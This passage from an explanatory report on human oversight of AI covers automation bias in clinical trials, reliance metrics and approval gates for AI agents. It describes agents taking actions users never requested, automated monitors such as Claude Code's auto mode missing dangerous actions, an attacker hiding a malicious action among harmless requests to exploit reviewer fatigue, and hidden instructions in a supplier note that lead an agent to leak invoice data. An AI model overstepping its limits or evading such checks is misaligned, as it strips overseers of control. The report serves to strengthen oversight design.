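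How much a prediction set helps also depends on who reads it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme kinds of reader. An expert who always recognises the right answer only needs it to be somewhere in the set, while someone who guesses also needs the set to be short.

A third design forces people to choose from the set. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. At each step, an AI agent scored the possible actions, and players could choose only among those that scored close to the best. The researchers tuned how close an action had to be. Players with this system scored about 30% higher than players without it and over 2% higher than the agent alone. Outperforming both is synergy, the hardest of the three aims of oversight.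 But players could not override the agent when it wrongly ruled out an action. Under such a system, a loan officer could not refuse a loan if refusal was missing from her list.

Experiments with scores suggest that information about the case at hand helps more than a general figure. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Ning Wang (2026) describes a study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance. Showing participants how the system had performed on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Decisions did not improve when participants were told only the system's overall accuracy.

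*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Each worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained a deliberate, serious error in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, together with a rating and a traffic light for each case that averaged the judgements of three language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark accuracy and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects. Wang's results suggest that most of the improvement came from the traffic light.

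People can also misread a display. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurses and shift planners saw forecasts surrounded by a shaded band that was wider when the forecast was more uncertain. When asked for the most uncertain day, they tended to pick the day the band was highest instead of the day it was widest, even after reading a short explanation.

A correct reading does not guarantee a good decision either. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw predictions about blood cells, each with an uncertainty score. They agreed with the prediction in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong predictions. Five people are too few for a reliable rate, and the score was misleading in some cases because the researchers deliberately included wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

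### When the agent is wrong and sure

Sending answers below a confidence cut-off to a person does not catch wrong answers given with high confidence. In the audit of GPT-5.6-sol, the 118 answers in the top confidence band included about 22 wrong ones, while the two bands below contained only 4. Sending every answer below 90% to a person would have missed most of the errors.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found the same problem in coding agents (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026). They gave three leading models of the time 100 programming tasks each, then asked a second agent built on the same model to estimate the probability that the finished code was right.

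| Model | Average predicted success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Across all the methods tested, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. Recalibration nearly eliminated the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the recalibrated estimates still barely separated good code from bad, with an AUC of 0.58.

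The reviewing agent did better when told to look for bugs than when told to judge whether the code was correct. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. Across the experiment, bug-hunting reduced the share of failed tasks that received high confidence from 72% to 45%, at about twice the cost. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, it only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount.

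A second opinion from a different model is not always a safeguard. When Kaddour and colleagues asked all three models before the work began whether each task would succeed, the models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Traffic lights that combine several models therefore call for caution.

The lender can also have an officer check a random sample of the loans that the agent approves with high confidence. Suppose the agent approves 500 loans a month at 95% confidence or more, and the officer checks 25 of them. If 2% of the approvals are wrong, she will find one mistake every two months on average and miss the other nineteen made in that time. If 18% are wrong, she should find four or five in the first month, which is enough to show the analyst that the stated confidence is far too high.

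## How well people judge the advice they are given

A loan officer who reads "approve, 90% likely to repay" still has to decide whether to follow this advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice that is right and rejecting advice that is wrong. She relies on the agent too much if she follows wrong advice, often because of automation bias, and too little if she rejects right advice, which denies the lender the benefit of a good agent.

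The easiest figure to collect is how often staff agree with the agent, since software can count agreement without knowing who was right, but it measures neither failure. Suppose an agent advises three officers on the same 100 loans, which they must either approve or refuse, and is right about 80 of them.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Agreement | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
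| Officer A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100 |
| Officer B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| Officer C | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60 |

Officer A judges the advice perfectly, officer B does no better than chance, and officer C does worse than chance. A manager who saw only the agreement rate couldn't tell them apart.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two separate rates from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues. Both require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice.

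- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Ideally both are 100%. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

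Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians each answer 16 written questions about skin conditions. After each answer, the physicians saw an AI assistant's answer and the passages it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64.3%) where only the AI was right, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 (64.6%) where only they were right. The higher average includes the other 17 cases, in which a physician gave up a right answer.

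### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and is not a doctor. Penda's AI Consult tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the patient's record as the officer fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red light. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is a warning the officer may open. Red opens a window the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

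Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a randomised trial of AI Consult. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Family physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

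Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The groups were unevenly distributed across clinics; one clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool might have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one. The trial found no significant effect, and its results make a large one unlikely.

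The officers' written work did improve. Experts reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. More specific measures, such as correct use of antibiotics and treatment of high blood pressure, did not improve. The review found no serious harm caused by the tool, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

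### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, unsafe and inappropriate 11 |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
| Was the officer's decision to follow it or not justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

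About 92% of the advice was good, but the experts considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about it unjustified. The low rate of full agreement, 19.5% of cases, therefore does not seem to reflect healthy independence.

Most of these mistakes must have been failures to use good advice. Only 82 alerts contained advice that the experts did not rate as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, so even if the officers handled all 82 badly, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned good advice. Officers ignored advice completely in only 232 cases. If following good advice in full always counted as justified, the officer followed part of the advice and wrongly left out the rest in at least 402 cases.

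The experts' verdicts are an imperfect standard. Where advice was only "mostly" appropriate, an officer may have had a good reason to leave something out, because the officer had examined the patient and the experts were reviewing records. The sample also contains only visits in which the AI raised a serious objection, so it can't show how often officers missed an error that the AI missed too.

### Why fewer errors did not mean fewer treatment failures

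An earlier study of AI Consult reported clearer benefits. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) analysed 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians access to the tool. Independent doctors, who did not know which visits involved it, rated the notes from a random sample of visits. After a month for settling in, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

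The two results are compatible because one study counted errors and the other counted patients who did badly. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet only 2% of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure, so most errors can't have led to one within 14 days. Alastair Denniston, who worked on the trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves.

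If failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, a 13% reduction in errors would lower failures from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.4. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10, so it would probably have missed an effect of this size. Korom and colleagues didn't find a clear benefit for patients either. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

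The ratings may also overstate how much care improved, since they could partly reflect better notes. The raters saw what clinicians wrote, and clinicians can add AI Consult's suggestions to their notes with little effort. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

The studies also differed in how hard Penda pushed clinicians to use the advice. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who never saw the alerts. Penda then assigned champions at each clinic, coached people individually and told clinicians how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to about 20%. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% fewer afterwards. The later trial added no incentives to follow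 the advice, so it tested the tool under ordinary conditions.

### Professionals who follow wrong advice

Kenyan clinicians also followed bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to consult the tool. Evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses, and clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of them (58%). By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

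Clinicians' reluctance to revise a plan could explain both figures, even if they did not find bad advice more convincing. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "follow" that advice by changing nothing, whereas beneficial advice often required extra work.

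Automation bias is easier to see in experiments with planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion* recounts an older study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Real systems may be wrong less often, but a mistake may be even harder to notice after a long run of good advice.

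Language models can also mislead people who know about the models' weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received some wrong recommendations with others who received only correct ones. Chanda and colleagues cite work of this kind in which flawed suggestions lowered accuracy even among people trained in AI.

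There is less evidence from everyday practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying from the chatbot, but the comparison would probably not detect a doctor who adopted a wrong diagnosis and wrote it in their own words.

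### Do explanations help?

The best-known remedy is to have the AI explain its advice so that people can check the reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and three groups saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

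| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was right or wrong. Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, but radiologists who saw it did not reject wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw almost no explanation. Some of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step. An advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three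 were wrong. The list of five possible diagnoses produced the worst results, although doctors commonly use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

Citations had opposite effects on the two kinds of reliance in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

| | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
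| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians often failed to notice when a cited passage discussed the right disease but did not support the answer. The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result fits other experiments, including one by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

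Explanations are a weak safeguard by themselves, but they are probably more useful when they contain something the reader can verify quickly. For example, a loan officer can check "income €3,000, from the March payslip" against the payslip, but "the applicant's finances appear stable" gives her nothing to check.

### Changing when people see the advice

Another remedy is for people to record their own decision before they see the AI's, which should make it harder for the advice to shape their first impression. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that clinicians did better with AI as either a first or a second opinion than with conventional resources. That supports using AI but doesn't show that deciding first is better. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues always answered first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the AI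 disagreed.

Deciding first gives the deployer the data to calculate both reliance rates, but it takes away most of the time saved by using an agent. The lender could require it for a random sample of applications, perhaps one in twenty, to measure its officers' judgement without slowing down every case.

A third approach is to show advice only when the person seems to be making a mistake. The first version of AI Consult waited for clinicians to ask. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but clinicians might skip it when a case looked familiar. An overconfident clinician could therefore miss the advice when they needed it. Penda's second version checks every visit in the background and interrupts only for a red alert. In the study by Korom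 and colleagues, the reduction in diagnostic errors was 32% in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 16% in all visits.

This design has to raise few false alarms and warn clinicians in time. In early tests, clinicians began ignoring alerts when there were too many. Penda also tried checking the record when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The tool now checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on from it. The absence of an alert can still mislead clinicians. Raters found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the final light for treatment was green.

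Penda's coaching also rewarded agreement with the AI, since its main measure was how many red alerts remained unresolved. That was fairly safe because experts rated only about 4% of the tool's red alerts unsafe or inappropriate. The same target would be a mistake for the original Epic sepsis model, because about seven in eight of its alerts were false.

The traffic-light rating that improved physicians' reasoning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* applies to the AI's advice instead of the doctor's plan. Among these remedies, it has some of the most direct evidence of helping people cope with wrong advice, but that evidence comes from one small trial with written cases.

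### Training with known wrong cases

A deployer can also let people practise on cases where it knows the AI is wrong, though there is little evidence that such training works. It could plausibly help, since people learn to stop checking after a long run of correct advice. Participants in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues also preferred looking for the AI's typical weaknesses to checking every answer. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes an exercise for second-year medical students, notes that there has been little empirical evaluation of automation bias at that stage of training.

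The lender could start by testing the officers each month. The analyst might slip ten old applications with deliberately wrong advice into their queue, with payment switched off. If the officers catch only three, their sign-off offers much less protection than the lender assumed. Discussing the seven they missed might help them improve, and the next test would show whether it had.

### When the agent is better than its overseer

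All these remedies assume that a person's judgement improves the result. Critics object that an overseer who is less accurate than the agent may add more errors than they remove. Suppose a loan officer reviews the agent's advice and can only approve or refuse each loan. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally serious, her review helps only if she overturns more wrong recommendations than right ones.

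| Agent is right | Wrong advice she corrects | Right advice she can overturn before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 of 200 | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| 95% | 30 of 50 | 30 of 950 (3.2%) |
| 99% | 6 of 10 | 6 of 990 (0.6%) |

In symbols, if a is the agent's accuracy, r the share of wrong advice she rejects and f the share of right advice she rejects, review helps only when

(1 − a) × r > a × f.

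As the agent improves, the reviewer has to be much more selective about overriding it to avoid making decisions worse. She can be less selective when a wrong override does little harm, such as when it only leads to a request for another payslip.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone but did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combinations tended to lose accuracy on decisions and do better on tasks that involved creating content. They also tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used much weaker AI than today's.

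Trials with language models have followed a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 improved physicians' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. According to *AI Consilium*, two later trials found that physicians benefited from AI, but physicians using AI did not automatically outperform AI alone.

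The usual reply is that people have information the agent lacks. Experiments with written cases leave out most of that information because the person and the AI read the same text, so they favour the AI more than real work does. In the Kenyan safety study, AI Consult flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is not a concern at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also recommended tests and medicines that the clinics did not have. The child protection trial by Grimon and Mills also suggests that people can still contribute when the software is good.

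It is harder to establish how often this extra information matters. Evaluators in the Kenyan study found that only 7 of 1,469 responses did not suit the patient's circumstances or the clinic's resources. But they also worked from the record, so they would have missed anything the clinician knew but didn't write down. The reply therefore justifies some overrides, but it is a weak defence of an officer who disagrees with the agent after rereading the same documents.

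The lender could separate the two situations by asking officers who want to depart from the advice to name any fact the agent lacked. If an applicant's employer has just announced layoffs, the officer would add that to the file and the agent would reassess the application, much as AI Consult does after a clinician changes the record. If the officer has no new fact, a second officer could review the file before she overrules the agent.

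## Action: approving, interrupting and reversing what the agent does

Once a loan officer has accepted the advice, the agent carries it out, and a good decision can still go wrong at this stage. For example, the agent might pay an approved loan into an account that the customer closed last year. The access rights that the data manager set earlier prevent some mistakes, but an agent that is allowed to pay out loans can still pay out the wrong one.

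People can control an agent's actions in at least six ways.

| Method | At the lender | When the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | An officer accepts or refuses "check the payslip, send the contract, pay €15,000" as a whole | Before the work starts |
| Approving each action | The agent stops before every step until an officer clicks "allow" | Just before each action |
| Standing rules | Managers write "never change a customer's account number" | In advance, for a whole class of actions |
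| Automated review with referral | A second program checks each action and passes doubtful ones to an officer | Only when the program refers an action |
| Interruption | An officer sees the wrong name on a letter and stops the agent | During the work |
| Reversal | An officer cancels the contract and recalls the payment | Afterwards |

An approval gate is a step at which the agent stops until a person accepts or refuses. One agent can have several gates. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent with one gate for its plan and another for the finished code.

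Gates also differ in the answers they accept, and many offer only "allow" or "deny". Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. For example, an officer who stops the agent from emailing an applicant's employer may object to the wording or to contacting employers at all. If she can only click "deny", she can't tell the agent which she meant, and it may try to send the employer a letter instead.

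Deployers usually combine gates with standing rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which the software first applies the rules that forbid actions, then the rules that allow them, and sends any action that neither set covers to a person. The lender might forbid changes to account numbers, allow dated notes in the case file, and leave payments above €3,000 to an officer.

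### Sorting actions by reversibility and by who is harmed

To write such rules, the lender has to sort its agent's actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Yan also records whether an action affects only the user or other people too, because the person who clicks "allow" may bear none of the harm.

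| | Harm falls mainly on the lender | Harm falls mainly on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Filing a note under the wrong heading | Booking a phone call for the wrong day |
| Possible to undo, at a cost | Paying out the same loan twice | Collecting a repayment twice, so that the rent bounces |
| Impossible to undo | Deleting the only record of a debt | Sending bank statements to a stranger |

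Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 actions by customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Requiring approval for only those actions would interrupt an agent about eight times per thousand actions. But nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where people can undo most file edits. The share of irreversible actions would be much higher for an agent that pays out loans or orders drugs.

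An approval request may not show what kind of action it is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, describes a routine command that builds a program from its source code. If the project contains a malicious component, the same command can also read the user's private login key, but the person approving it sees only the ordinary command.

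### How many dangerous commands people stop

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of approval gates. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode is an automated check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

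The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 of them (89.0%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change.

Using both might seem better than either alone. Anthropic's figures show how much the testers would have added.

| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
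| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. Adding the testers would have reduced that only to 110, or 10.4%, because they stopped just 5% of the commands auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it stopped. The combined miss rate may be higher in practice, since the testers and auto mode worked separately, and people might look less carefully if they knew that software had already checked a command.

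In ordinary use of Claude Code, users refuse 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may refuse a plan because they want the work done another way. These rates don't show how many dangerous plans users catch.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the test to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and a programmer might look harder at a command that would delete her own database. The test covered only coding. The testers were also answering a stream of mostly routine requests, so the results are weak evidence of how well they could judge one command with time to think. For high-stakes changes to systems already in use, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

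Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### How the automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three steps.

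1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow standing rule.
2. Changes to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review and undo them.
3. A second model judges everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only about the actions that it flagged.

The second model receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous.

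On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the quick pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the longer reasoning cut this to 0.4%. But it also let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the quick pass missed 6.6% and the full check missed 17%. In most of the misses the team examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history.

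When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so people see few of the blocked actions.

The lender could have a second model check payments in the same way, but ordinary software is better where the rule is exact. A few lines of code can compare the account number on a payment with the one in the signed contract and give the same answer every time.

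### Standing rules that decide nothing

Standing rules should spare people from answering the same question repeatedly, and Yan tested whether they also protect people better. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

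One group approved every action, and another decided only on those that an automated review referred to them. The third group began by setting four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
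| Automated review with referral | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group with standing rules did worst. It did statistically significantly worse than the group that approved each action, but its difference from the group with automated review was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision until the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. All the private-data actions were unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any useful work, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for those too.

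The automated review in this experiment correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to every participant, but participants approved 46% of them. Accurate detection therefore offers limited protection if a person can still approve the action. Claude Code avoids some of this problem by blocking an action first and asking later, if at all.

Some approvals may have been sensible, however, because a traveller who never asked for a $12 insurance policy may be glad of the offer. Participants had nothing real at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan recruited extra people for the group with standing rules after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so the lender would learn little about its protection by asking officers whether they feel in control.

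Rules can also be too permissive. Anthropic reports that 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users have a rule allowing any command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. Auto mode ignores such rules.

A more specific rule can settle more cases safely. Instead of "ask about payments", the lender could write "pay only into the account named in the signed contract, and ask if the customer changed it in the past 30 days". Yan suggests that software could propose such rules after a person has approved several similar requests. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a person should confirm each proposed rule before it takes effect.

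### Approvals that become a habit

Habituation is the decline in attention that comes with seeing many similar requests. Anthropic's test suggests that it can set in within one session. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it over seven months on GitHub, a site where programmers share projects. When a coding agent proposes a change there, a human reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment. The researchers compared earlier and later reviews by each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten such proposals, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

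| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time until the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. The longer time is probably due more to a growing queue than to slower reading.

Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall. The agents' proposals did not get smaller either. But the agents received updates that year, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments suggests habituation, because someone who still checked carefully would keep commenting. That inference is weak, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. They had no measure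 of code quality, so they can't separate the two explanations.

They suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. The lender can measure the problem more directly by including a few payments to the wrong account in the officers' monthly test.

### Attention as a limited budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a budget that every request uses up. In this model, the chance that a person stops a dangerous action at request number ℓ is

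r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the person can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the person catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately difficult. A language model scored the risk of the unclear ones. The simulation varied how many actions the software referred to a person.

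| Requests before tiring (C) | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Software that refers too few actions to the human reviewer lets dangerous ones through, but referring too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. If C is 25 and the software refers 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval.

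These results follow from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured in people. The curve starts with a reviewer who misses nothing, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. It also includes no recovery after a break. The exact percentages therefore mean little for the lender, but the idea of a budget is still useful. Officers who have to approve every dated note in a case file will have less attention left for payments.

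### What the request shows

People also approve dangerous actions because the request leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice data into a file. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

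The researchers had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
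| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last display would show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence, compared with showing the log, is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did no better with the consequence stated than with the log.

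Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than most workers would see. A reviewer who gets one unsafe request in a thousand would probably be less watchful, even with the best display.

The software that traces where each file came from can also block actions by itself. In a separate test with two agents and 120 attacks on each, it reduced the unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also stopped four legitimate tasks per agent that would otherwise have succeeded. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the software should block clear violations and send cases with missing evidence to a person, stating what is missing. At the lender, the software would block a payment that didn't match the contract and send the case to an officer if the contract named no account.

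### Interrupting the agent

Experienced users of coding agents tend to approve less and interrupt more. In the usage study from February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), and experienced users in about 9%.

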